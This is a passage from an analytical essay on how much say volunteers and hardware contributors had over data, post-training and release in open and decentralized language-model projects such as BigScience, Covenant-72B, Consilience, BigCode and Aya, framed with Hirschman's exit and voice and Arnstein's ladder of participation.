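| Covenant-72B | DCLM, then a short phase on mixed material | Covenant AI |

FineWeb and DCLM are filtered versions of Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied much of ROOTS. FineWeb-2 extends the approach to many other languages, and The Stack contains computer code. The people who built these collections had already decided which web pages were good enough to include, and they may have influenced the views expressed in Covenant-72B's output more than everyone who contributed GPUs.

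For Consilience, Nous selected about 14 trillion tokens from FineWeb and 4 trillion from FineWeb-2, the latter with "some less common languages removed". It also added about 0.2 trillion tokens of code, repeated to make 1 trillion. Nous wanted a model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with removing languages, though it may have had good practical reasons, such as poor-quality text. Three speakers of one of these languages could have added it at BigScience, whereas a speaker who lent Nous a GPU through Psyche would have helped train the model only on the remaining languages.

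Covenant AI used about 1.09 trillion tokens of DCLM web text for the main part of its run. The peers then trained on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material that the company had chosen for the annealing phase.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took its 285,000 tasks from existing collections and used a smaller model to filter them by difficulty. Earlier tests had shown that a model learned very little when many of the problems were too easy or too hard for it. The filtering had a sound technical basis, but the choice of subjects was also a choice about what the model should be good at. Each task needed an answer that a program could mark right or wrong, which excluded questions such as how to comfort a grieving friend, whatever the contributors might have thought of them.

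The coordinator could also change the training data partway through a run. About 80 per cent of the way through INTELLECT-1, the team noticed that the model was already much better at predicting code than ordinary text. It halved the share of code, dropped the separate mathematics and DCLM datasets, and raised the share of FineWeb-Edu from 55 to 80 per cent. Contributors could follow the run on a public dashboard, but the machines they had lent simply switched to the new mixture.

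Contributors had even less to do with post-training, the stage where developers have the most control over how a model responds to users. After the distributed part of INTELLECT-1 ended, the team carried out 16 rounds of supervised fine-tuning and eight of preference training, which trains a model to favour some answers over others. It then merged versions of the model in 16 ways to combine their strengths. Some of the training signal came from the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. INTELLECT-1 presumably picked up some of that model's behaviour, including behaviour that resulted from Meta's decisions.

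One hardware contributor, Arcee AI, may have had real influence over INTELLECT-1's post-training. Besides lending computing power, it supplied the software for merging models, generating training examples and learning from Llama's outputs. Three of its staff co-wrote the technical report. They probably helped decide how to post-train the model, and if so, they had a say because they joined the research team. The owners known only as "kiteman" and "washout_segment_0b" apparently just lent machines.

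Covenant AI fine-tuned the model for conversation separately from the network of peers. It trained the model in two stages on about 15 billion tokens of examples covering chat, programming, mathematics, science and tasks for AI agents. Covenant AI chose all the examples, so a peer who had spent months helping to train the base model had no part in deciding how the chat model should answer a question about abortion or refuse a dangerous request.

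### The projects in late 2026

Prime Intellect no longer needed volunteers' machines for its next major model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model built on GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect did all the training over two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs with very fast connections. For reinforcement learning, it used 16 of the cluster's eight-GPU machines to train the model and 44 to generate answers, the job that contributors' computers had done for INTELLECT-2.

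Outsiders could also contribute by writing reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can publish one on the Environments Hub, an open registry, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on tasks from it. Writing an environment gives a person much more to decide than lending a GPU, because the scoring rule determines what counts as a good answer. But Prime Intellect still chose which environments to use. People had published more than 500 by late 2025, some of them through the company's residency and bounty programmes, and Senghaas and colleagues say INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of what was available.

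Psyche's first run stopped well short of its original goal. Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues put the run's checkpoint at 1.2 trillion, or 6 per cent of the plan. The checkpoint scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25. Nous said the run had shown that training over the internet could work at this scale, and that it would now focus on making better models. It planned to run smaller experiments to find the best mixture of data, and to use Psyche to train a version of Hermes 4 on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

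People at Nous picked the datasets and the ByteDance model for these runs, although Nous described the runs as coordinated by programs on the Solana blockchain "with no human intermediary". That description may be true of how machines join a run and exchange results. It is unclear whether Psyche has opened a major run to everyone, as Nous promised. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues still classed Consilience as whitelisted.

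When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, it lost the network on which it had trained its model. Bittensor's payments had attracted the peers, and Gauntlet ran on its blockchain. Unchained also reported an allegation that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, had arranged large sales of the network's token to put financial pressure on Covenant AI. The token's price fell by about 15 per cent after Covenant AI announced its departure, according to The Block. The two sides had once worked closely together, and Steeves is a co-author of the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

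If the allegations are true, Covenant AI had contributed a great deal to Bittensor but could not change its rules, and its main option was to leave. A peer would have had much the same problem with Covenant AI. Covenant-72B can still be downloaded, but the company would need another way to recruit and pay contributors before it could train a successor in the same way.

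## Projects that gave volunteers more than one role

Three projects between 2021 and 2024 gave volunteers some control over what the models learned. The people who lent machines to INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B had no such control. Volunteers for sahajBERT lent computing time and checked how the software handled Bengali. Members of BigCode helped build a model for programming code, and outside programmers could withdraw their code from its training data. Contributors to Aya wrote examples used to train a model to answer people.

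### sahajBERT

In May 2021, shortly after BigScience won its computing time, a team mainly from Hugging Face and the Russian technology company Yandex trained a Bengali language model on volunteers' computers. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team chose Bengali because it has over 230 million native speakers but few models of its own. Thomas Wolf and Yacine Jernite, who helped lead BigScience, co-wrote the paper.

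The team recruited volunteers on Hugging Face's online forum with a post titled *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*. The team said there that participants needed only an account with Google Colab, a service that lends people a GPU through a web browser. Native speakers could check the software that split up the text, and volunteers could also suggest ways to clean the text. Anyone could run the training program, including people who knew no Bengali. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other people joined.

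Before training began, the Bengali-speaking volunteers used a group chat to check part of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model reads. Some Bengali letters have two encodings that look identical on screen, and a model treats them as different letters unless the tokenizer converts them to one form. The volunteers also checked the program that divided text into sentences, which had to recognize the vertical bar that Bengali uses as a full stop. Someone who could not read Bengali would easily have missed mistakes like these. Diskin and colleagues do not list the corrections that came out of the chat, so it is hard to judge how much the volunteers changed.

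The participants also chose the model's name in a poll. This was their clearest collective decision, though it did not affect how the model worked.

The organizers chose the data, and their announcement already named the two sources, Bengali Wikipedia and the Bengali part of OSCAR, the web collection that BigScience later used. Wikipedia supplied about 13 per cent of the documents, but the organizers sampled it at twice the normal rate to allow for differences in size and quality, which raised its share of the training examples to 23 per cent. Volunteers could have suggested changes, such as adding more fiction, but the organizers had not promised to act on suggestions.

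Volunteers had to submit a username and wait for approval, because the organizers wanted only people who cared about the result. The volunteers used 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 running at once, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Diskin and colleagues designed the software so that training would be mathematically equivalent to training on an ordinary cluster. As computer owners, the volunteers were therefore as interchangeable as the peers in Covenant-72B, and any influence they had came from knowing Bengali.

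Training took eight days. The model had 17 million parameters and learned by guessing hidden words in text, so it could not hold a conversation. It sorted news articles by topic with 92 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for XLM-R, a multilingual model with 33 times as many parameters. It was slightly worse than XLM-R at finding names in text. Fourteen volunteers then spent 22 days training a larger version, which did better on both tests. These were good results in 2021 for a group using mostly free or cheap hardware, but they provide little evidence about training a modern chatbot this way.

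In the forum post *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, the organizers asked volunteers what kind of model to train in a later run and which data to use. These choices would have mattered much more than the name, but the post did not explain how anyone would decide between competing suggestions.

The project based its public credit on computing time. The model's page, published by the volunteer group Neuropark, ranks contributors by how long their machines ran, with the leader at almost 12 days. A speaker who spent a week correcting the tokenizer but lent no GPU would not appear in that ranking. The page's section on limitations and bias is still marked as work in progress.

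### BigCode

BigCode followed BigScience's example more closely. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, suggested the project to Wolf in Utrecht, and their two companies signed an agreement that set its terms. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that ServiceNow's staff spent several months collecting code from GitHub before the project opened to others in September 2022. By then, the companies had also set the goal of matching Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

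BigCode's members needed a professional research background and time to contribute. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants, about a third of them in the United States. They could join any working group and propose new ones, which the steering committee had to approve. The working groups made most decisions. If a group couldn't reach one, its leader tried to settle the matter, and the steering committee decided as a last resort. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, and the core team that supported them also came from the two companies. BigCode put the companies' final say in writing, whereas Hugging Face's power at BigScience had been informal.

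Members still affected the training data. A model cannot reliably credit the people whose code it uses, so legal specialists helped BigCode identify 193 types of licence that do not require credit. This helped the project more than double its dataset, The Stack, to 6.4 terabytes.

BigCode also gave people outside the project a limited right to have their code removed from its dataset. Programmers could enter their GitHub username in an online tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see whether the dataset included their work. If it did, they could send a removal request in two clicks, and BigCode would check that it came from their GitHub account. BigCode kept a record of removed code so that it would not return in later versions. *The Stack* (2022) describes a slower original procedure, in which programmers had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private page and submit the request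 there. They had to remove all of their public projects or none.

Few people used this right. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes BigCode's first model, reports that BigCode received nine requests by the first deadline and removed 138 repositories (GitHub project folders) in response. That deadline fell four days after BigCode announced the dataset and two weeks before it announced the lookup tool, so most people with code in the dataset had almost no chance to meet it. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its larger model, StarCoder, in early 2023, 44 people had opted out. For the next model, BigCode announced the training run on X and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), it then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations. These held 22,066 files, about 0.003 per cent of the roughly 654 million in the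 dataset.

The low numbers could mean that most programmers did not mind, or that most never heard about the dataset. BigCode members held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But the participants were mainly researchers, engineers and community managers from North America and Europe, and many had chosen to attend events about data rights. Some people who opted out said BigCode should have asked for permission first. Others thought it unfair to use their work without paying them, worried about legal liability, or considered their code too poor to be useful for training.

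An opt-out passes the test of influence for the author's own files, since BigCode keeps them if she does nothing and removes them if she objects. But she can't use it to make BigCode include more accounting software or leave out somebody else's surveillance software. Only a repository's owner can opt out, so a programmer who wrote half the code in a friend's project could not withdraw it. Open licences let other people copy code into their own repositories, and *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that such copies are hard to remove. BigCode also could not remove code from a model it had already trained.

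However, removing code from the dataset could affect other projects' models. A programmer who opted out in time for The Stack v2 probably changed Consilience's training data very slightly, because Consilience used code from that version.

Hugging Face and ServiceNow kept control of the hardware. StarCoder was trained on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 GPUs, and Hugging Face also hosted the data and the model. They released StarCoder under a licence with use restrictions like BLOOM's, adapted for code. The licence also requires anyone who shares a modified version to supply documentation at least as good as the original's.

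BigCode also paid workers who had no comparable role in decisions. It hired 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and other private information in samples of code, and used their labels to train a program that hid such information in StarCoder's training data. Hughes and colleagues say they set the pay to match the purchasing power of the highest state minimum wage in the United States. The workers' judgements affected what the program learned to recognize, but BigCode had already decided what counted as private.

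### Aya

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, invited volunteers to work on fine-tuning data. Nearly all such data was in English, and translated examples often missed cultural context. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which 2,997 people from 119 countries registered to help. Anyone fluent in a language could take part without a research background. Almost half of the users reached the project's website on a phone.

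Volunteers could do three kinds of work:

- They could write a prompt and a good answer to it. An Igbo speaker, for example, asked how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival and described the feast, the music and the giving of thanks.
- They could edit an existing pair, which might come from another volunteer or from a machine translation.
- They could give a pair a thumbs up or down.

The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, and volunteers wrote about two-thirds of the pairs from scratch. The organizers set the rules for inclusion. An edited pair had to differ from the original by at least five characters, and a language needed at least 50 contributions.

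Volunteers influenced the list of languages through how much they contributed. The organizers began with 101 languages, some of which attracted too few contributions to make the dataset. Wolof was not on the original list, but the organizers added it because its speakers contributed so much. Volunteers called Language Ambassadors took on leading roles for particular languages. Contributors also argued with the organizers about what counted as a separate language rather than a dialect.

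Contributors also had wide freedom in what they wrote. The Telugu ambassador reported that the group included as many Sathakams as it could find, a traditional form of poetry taught in schools. In languages such as Japanese and Yoruba, a writer has to choose how formally to address the reader. The organizers left this choice to the volunteers and told those who were unsure to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model. By choosing, each volunteer also expressed a view on how the model should behave.

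Fine-tuning turns answers like these into targets for the model. If the training data comes from several sources, the developers try to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k} w_k \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $D_k$ is one source of data, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer to it, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The weight $w_k$ is the share of training examples that come from source *k*. Training makes the volunteer's answer more likely, including its tone and its assumptions. If she had written a different answer, the training would have pushed the model in a different direction.

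If the volunteers' data had a weight of 25 per cent, an Aya volunteer who wrote 2,000 pairs, about 1 per cent of the dataset, would supply 0.25 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. She would decide what her examples taught the model, though her share would be much smaller than a GPU owner's in Covenant-72B.

Half of the languages had 15 or fewer contributors, and in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. One person wrote all the Sindhi data and another all the Zulu data. Singh and colleagues warn that the data for such languages may reflect one contributor's opinions. Other volunteers were supposed to review each contribution, but that safeguard is weak when a language has only one active contributor.

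The organizers also guided what volunteers wrote. They awarded points for each contribution and published a leaderboard, and halfway through the project they added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings. Their guidelines encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became noticeably longer after they added the score. A model trained on these answers would probably give longer replies, whether or not a particular volunteer preferred short ones.

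The team that trained the model, not the volunteers, set the weights, $w_k$ (*Aya Model*, 2024). The volunteers' pairs were enough for only 0.7 per cent of the training budget, so the team sampled them more heavily, up to 25 per cent in one version of the mixture. The rest came from translated and converted datasets. Wolof speakers had added their language to the dataset, but the team left it out of the training, presumably because the existing model being fine-tuned did not cover Wolof.

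Some volunteers became more deeply involved. *Aya Dataset* has 33 authors, and 14 of them, including the first three, list Cohere's open research community as their affiliation, so organizers and volunteers were not strictly separate. Cohere published the dataset under an Apache licence, which let contributors use it for their own purposes. The Malagasy ambassador, for instance, planned events to build speech software for people who cannot read.

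Other people had less opportunity to take part, for reasons the organizers could not control. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar, and power cuts interrupted meetings in several countries. Contributors were active for only five days on average.

### Newer projects that pool hardware

Most of the recent volunteer runs have kept contributors out of decisions about content. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Each machine held only part of the model, and Pluralis hopes this method will lead to "collectively owned" models that no single participant can take away. But Pluralis ran services that saved copies of the model during training, and the contributors' machines all used FineWeb-Edu, an existing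 collection of educational web pages.

Project Tapestry comes closer to combining contributed hardware with contributed content. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched it in April 2026. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers and data, then exchanges only the weights. The partners are not interchangeable because they train on different texts.

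The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that organizations in India, Australia and the United States completed the first trials in September 2026. The Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first. It received only a couple of updates from the Australian site and probably learned little from that site's data. A partner with weak hardware may therefore have less influence on the others' models, however valuable its texts are. In a separate test, training on culturally specific data changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

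Partners can adapt their own versions of the model to their values, but the AI Alliance promises that these choices will "never leak into the shared global base". This protects each partner from the others' preferences, but it also means that a partner's adaptations affect only its own version. The partners' rights over the shared model are less clear. The AI Alliance lists provisional working groups on data governance and participation, and it offers data contributors some input into governance, but it has not described a binding vote. It planned to train its first base model by the end of 2026. Tapestry is mainly for institutions, so an individual with one GPU and a collection of family letters would need another way to take part.

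In March 2025, Vana, a network for personal data, announced plans for a model called COLLECTIVE-1 with Flower Labs, which makes software for distributed training. The model would learn from individuals' messages, health records and other private data while the contributors kept ownership. There seem to be no published results from a finished model.

No large run from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people who lent machines binding votes on the training data, either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work on blockchains and AI, argues that data and values are suitable for community decisions because they involve competing interests, and that technical design is better left to specialists. It also warns that blockchain communities have struggled with low turnout and vote buying. If votes were proportional to computing power, the owner of a data centre could outvote hundreds of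 people with one GPU each.

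## How much influence participants had over each decision

Someone who dislikes a project's decisions can leave (exit) or argue for a change (voice). In *Exit and voice*, the economist Albert Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. People can also combine them, for instance by threatening to leave unless something changes.

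Leaving is usually easier than objecting. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman treats leaving an organization as generally no burden unless a person feels loyal to it, whereas objecting takes time, effort and sometimes money. A GPU owner can leave a decentralized run by closing a program. A Bengali speaker at BigScience who thought the filters removed too much had to look through web pages, write comments and perhaps join a call late at night. Hirschman added that the effort of objecting can become a benefit. That probably applied to many BigScience volunteers, who had joined to learn something or because they believed in the project.

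Open weights add a third power, the ability to fork the model. A 1994 extract from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* describes dissatisfied groups that withdraw from society and set up their own "scene". People who fork a model do something similar, but they take a complete copy of the model with them.

People who take part in a decision can have a great deal of influence over it or almost none. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) used a ladder with eight rungs to rank the ways American city programmes involved residents. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Under placation, for example, residents may give advice, but the people in power keep the right to decide. Partnership lets residents negotiate. Under delegated power and citizen control, the top two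 rungs, residents hold most of the seats or manage the programme themselves. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification.

At BigScience, one person could be on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation for different decisions. A volunteer on the scientific committee could only give advice, which is placation. In a working group, she could negotiate with the chairs, which is closer to partnership. If she and two colleagues added their language, they had something like delegated power over a small part of the data. A Covenant-72B contributor received information about the training data but had no formal way to comment on it.

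### Who made each decision

The table shows who decided each of seven matters and whether outsiders could change the result. "Outsiders" means people who were neither BigScience founders nor members of a decentralized run's core team.

| Decision | BigScience | Compute-only runs |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Organizers chose the first eight, and speakers added others. Yes, if they did the work. | The coordinator. No. |
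| Sources | Participants chose sources for 62% of the text, and the data team added OSCAR. Yes, for part of the text. | The coordinator, from existing collections. No. |
| Filtering | Native speakers set thresholds for web text in 13 languages. Yes. | The makers of the collections, then the coordinator. No. |
| Objective | The founders chose to build a large language model, and a working group chose its design. Only the design. | The coordinator. No. |
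| Post-training | Researchers in the workshop. Probably, if they joined the work. | The coordinator. No, with Arcee AI as a possible exception. |
| Licence | Working groups on law, ethics and model governance. Yes. | The coordinator. No. |
| Release | The founders planned an open release, and working groups set conditions. Only the conditions. | The coordinator. Not formally, but some contributors held full copies. |

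Four of these answers are open to dispute.

The 62 per cent figure overstates participants' influence over BigScience's sources because it includes web collections that participants selected as a whole. Their influence was also greatest in the languages with the least text. A volunteer who suggested a good Swahili website changed what BLOOM learned about Swahili, but Swahili made up only a tiny part of ROOTS.

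Akiki and colleagues stress that BigScience's organizers contacted people while the project's goals were still taking shape, but the founders had already applied for computing time to train a very large language model. A volunteer could have persuaded the architecture group to use a different design, but probably not to decide against building the model at all.

Nous Research would object to the answer on post-training. According to a summary by TWiT, a podcast network, the company's position is that users control alignment through system prompts and post-training tools. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. It gives a user real control over the answers she gets, without her having to persuade a committee. But it doesn't affect the answers other people get, and it works only within what the model has learned, so it couldn't make up for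 the languages that Nous removed from Consilience's training data.

Every peer that contributed compute to Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the current model, so any peer could have published it, though perhaps not lawfully, even if Covenant AI had decided to keep it private. The peers did not have the chat version, which the company trained separately. Most BigScience volunteers lacked this power over BLOOM. Many could not log in to the supercomputer where BigScience trained it, so they depended on the organizers to release it.

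### What happened when contributors left Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues' figures on Covenant-72B show how much influence a contributor could have by leaving. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, out of a maximum of 20. The other 7.5 were not all good substitutes, because Gauntlet, the scoring software, rejected some submissions that failed its checks or looked poor. An average below 20 also means that some rounds had empty places. A good peer who left might therefore have had no replacement in the next round.

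New peers soon replaced those who left, however, because Covenant AI had designed the rewards to encourage this. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, about four times as many as the system used in an average round, so the run could evidently continue while most of its contributors changed. The true number of peers may be higher because Lidin and colleagues counted registration numbers, which can pass from one owner to another.

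Leaving a place empty for a round did little harm to training. With 16 updates instead of 17, the model learned from 6 per cent less text in that round, and the average of the updates was about 3 per cent noisier.

A large group of peers could have done more by leaving together. Suppose half of them had wanted more Swahili in the data and stopped work in protest. Each peer processed *b* tokens per round, or about 11.8 million. If *R* peers contribute to each round, the number of rounds needed to get through *T* tokens is

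$$N = \frac{T}{R \times b}.$$

The main phase of training used about 1.09 trillion tokens. With 20 peers, that takes about 4,620 rounds, or 68 days at just over 21 minutes per round. With 10 peers, it takes about 136 days. The protest would have delayed Covenant AI by more than two months and made the model's updates noisier, but the remaining peers would still have trained on the same English-heavy web collection, so it would not have shifted the model towards Swahili.

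Midway through the run, fewer peers than expected were taking part, for reasons that seem to have had nothing to do with the data. The team had planned to lower the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. At the existing pace, the rate would have fallen too early, and the model would have learned little from the remaining text. At around step 80,000, the team therefore held the rate steady for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or almost a week of training) and then let it fall as planned. The change must have altered the final weights slightly, but the missing peers did not choose how.

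Leaving can also work as a signal. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of Hirschman's book, notes that a group may change its practices when people leave. For that to happen, the group has to know why they left. Gauntlet would have recorded only that a peer had stopped submitting updates, which could equally have happened because the power failed or the peer found a better-paying customer. Peers who left in protest would have had to explain why in public, as Covenant AI did when it accused Bittensor's co-founder of keeping control of the network. Hirschman observed that people who leave in a spectacular way come closer to voice.

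Nous Research trained Consilience on a network called Psyche. It explains that a training run on Psyche goes back to waiting if the number of participants falls below a minimum, so enough contributors could stop a run by leaving together. A single contributor could not keep her share of the text out of the model by leaving, because when a machine stops responding, Psyche's coordinator contract removes it and other machines train on the text it had received.

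Nous presents easy exit as an advantage. Owners can withdraw their machines at fairly short notice when they find more profitable work, which should make them more willing to lend idle machines and so lower the cost of training. This is good for owners who care about money. But because the coordinator plans for departures from the start, a contributor who leaves in protest has little leverage.

A BigScience volunteer could change BLOOM's content by leaving. If a language had only three willing speakers and one of them quit, the model might have lost that language. But Hirschman warned that voice, meaning members' efforts to change an organization from within, weakens when its most valuable members leave. A volunteer who quit in disgust at the web crawl could no longer help those who stayed argue against it.

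### When a large provider could bargain

A boycott would change a model's values only if the coordinator changed the data or the training to end the boycott. The coordinator could instead wait, pay more, recruit new contributors or train on less text. Its incentive to concede would depend largely on how much computing power it stood to lose. If contributors with a share *s* of the machines leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining work takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long. Losing one Covenant-72B peer out of 17 would add about 6 per cent to the remaining time. Losing a company with half the machines would double it.

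Some training runs have depended on a few large providers. In a 2024 test, Nous Research trained a model with 15 billion parameters on machines from five providers: Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. If they had contributed equally, losing any one would have made the rest of the training take 25 per cent longer. Northern Data, a German company, could have asked for more German text as a condition of staying. Nous reports no such request, and a company that rents out computers would probably have cared more about payment or publicity.

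A provider has more bargaining power if the coordinator has a deadline and cannot quickly find similar machines. Whitelisting also helps providers, because the coordinator must approve any replacement and a few named companies can easily talk to each other. Dozens of peers known mainly by their registration numbers would find it harder to organize. Nous reduced its dependence on any one provider by letting new machines join during training, and reported that individual machine failures did not affect the test.

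Even a successful demand would give influence to whoever owned the most hardware. If Oracle persuaded a coordinator to change the training data, the owner of four RTX 3090s would have no more say than before.

### Asking Nous for a different model

Outside BigScience, people could have a voice without joining a working group. Nous invited people to contribute ideas for models on its forum and on Discord, a chat service. Heins (2020) quotes Hirschman's definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change" an objectionable state of affairs, which would include a forum post asking for more African languages.

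Nous Research's forum provides little sign that this worked. By May 2026, the thread "Psyche's Next Training Run" (March 2025) had 249 views and no replies, and "Psyche - Future Directions" (October 2025) had 141 views and no replies. Threads about hardware drew more replies. One in the forum's *Psyche Network* section, about contributions from mining pools (groups that combine their computers to earn cryptocurrency), received six. Someone who was building a computer with a new graphics card and asked about the odds of contributing "in some meaningful way" received four.

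These numbers are very small, and they don't show that nobody had suggestions. Regular participants may have preferred Discord, where conversations move faster and are harder to trace later. Some people who viewed the threads may have replied to Nous elsewhere.

There seems to be no public record of Nous Research adopting a suggestion from either place. When Nous announced Psyche's next phase, it said it would mix six named datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and a collection of text from PDF files, with more to come. It did not credit anyone in the community with choosing the datasets or the base model. Nous staff could still have picked up an idea in conversation without recording where it came from.

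In principle, Nous's plan to choose the mixture through small experiments gives outsiders a way to influence it. Nous hopes that researchers will test ideas in parallel and that Psyche will then train the promising ones at a larger scale. Somebody who showed that adding Yoruba text improved a small model would have a better argument than somebody who only asked for it. BigScience's architecture group made its technical choices in much the same way. But Nous would still decide what counted as an improvement, and a test of mathematics or English comprehension might show no benefit from Yoruba.

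The forum counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Nous could read the posts and change its plans, but it had not committed to answering them. BigScience's consensus rule required a group to address relevant concerns before going ahead, a modest commitment but much more than participants get from a forum.

### Making a separate version

Forking a model does not require persuading anyone. A Tanzanian publisher that thinks Covenant-72B is too weak in Swahili can download the weights, train the model further on its own novels and release the result. It does not need to find two other speakers or convince the coordinator. The publisher controls its own version to the degree Arnstein called citizen control, and no BigScience volunteer had that much control over BLOOM.

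The computing needed depends on how much the publisher wants to change. Covenant AI turned its base model into a chat model with about 14.8 billion tokens of examples, 1.3 per cent as much text as it used for pre-training. At the speed of the main run, one peer's machine with eight B200 GPUs would process that much text in about 17 days, but would need about three and a half years to repeat the pre-training. A company or university department could therefore afford to change how the model answers questions, but few could afford to repeat the pre-training on different text.

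Smaller models are easier to fork. Nous designed Consilience so that a single data-centre server could train it and one RTX 3090 could run it. The woman who lent four RTX 3090s to INTELLECT-2 could have run Consilience at home, but she would have needed to rent better hardware to retrain the whole model. She could instead have used a cheaper method that adjusts only a small number of weights, which is often enough to change a model's tone or teach it a specialized task.

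Many people modify open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examines 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and describes a growing group of developers who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. Unaffiliated users accounted for about a third of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Many of these developers only make a model smaller or easier to run, which presumably leaves most of its values unchanged.

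People who fork a model also need to know what data it was trained on. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. The decentralized projects disclosed their training data by naming the public datasets they used. Somebody who objects to those datasets can inspect them and, with enough money, train on different data.

A fork does not change the original model, so people who download Covenant-72B get the same weights even if someone has published a fork that works better for Swahili speakers. If a bank uses the original to answer customers in Dar es Salaam, those customers gain nothing from the fork unless the bank switches, and many of them would not know which model the bank uses. A change to ROOTS, by contrast, affected everyone who used BLOOM, including people who had never heard of BigScience.

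Forks can still put pressure on the original team. Open-source project leaders have long had a reason to listen to their programmers, who can take the code elsewhere if ignored. Covenant-72B's peers already had the model on their machines during training, so ten of them could have left together and tried to continue training it on different text. They would have needed their own storage, their own checks and some way to reward one another, and with half as many machines, training would have been half as fast. Even so, this would have threatened Covenant AI much more than ten peers switching off their machines.

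### Participation as unpaid work

Researchers have warned that AI projects can use the word "participation" for much less generous arrangements. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. The last requires long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Sloane and colleagues argue that many people already do work that contributes to machine learning without knowing it. For example, photographers supplied the pictures for image datasets, and web users label photographs to prove they are human. The researchers want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree.

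By this standard, both BigScience and the decentralized projects relied on unpaid work by the people who wrote the web pages in Common Crawl. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) would hesitate to call these writers participants, since *Power to the People?* argues that participating requires a person to know about it. The difference is partly one of vocabulary. Calling the writers participants draws attention to what developers owe them, but it also lets developers boast about how many people took part.

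The volunteers differ because they knew what they were joining. BigScience could not pay them, but it credited hundreds as authors and let them use the results. Covenant-72B's peers earned tokens, so compute-only participation does better on pay. Sloane and colleagues would probably still argue that payment makes a person a supplier without giving them a larger part in the design.

### Participation as legitimation

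Sloane and colleagues also warn against "participation-washing", in which an organization invites people to take part so that a decision it has already made looks fair. Arnstein had similarly complained in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim that they considered all sides.

The criticism fits some of the language that decentralized projects use. Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as evidence that "fully democratized, non-whitelisted participation" is possible. They use "democratized" to mean that they removed the whitelist, and they don't claim to have asked peers what the model should learn. The word still suggests more than the run offered, because a reader could easily take it to mean that contributors governed the run.

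BigScience is open to a subtler version of the charge, because Hugging Face earned goodwill from a project in which volunteers did much of the work and the company often resolved matters when deadlines approached. The organizers knew about this danger. Akiki and colleagues cite research on how technology companies' large role can hold back work on social impact, and on how talk of inclusion can reinforce harmful ways of thinking. They also published the workshop's failures. The best reply to the charge is that volunteers changed things that mattered to the model, such as its languages and filters, which organizers who only wanted approval would not have needed to allow.

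Birhane and colleagues also worry about who benefits from the results. Their example is a translation project by Masakhane, the African language network that later helped BigScience find sources. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part, moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. The project produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But large companies could use the data to improve their own products and become the recognized authorities on African languages, while the speakers gain little.

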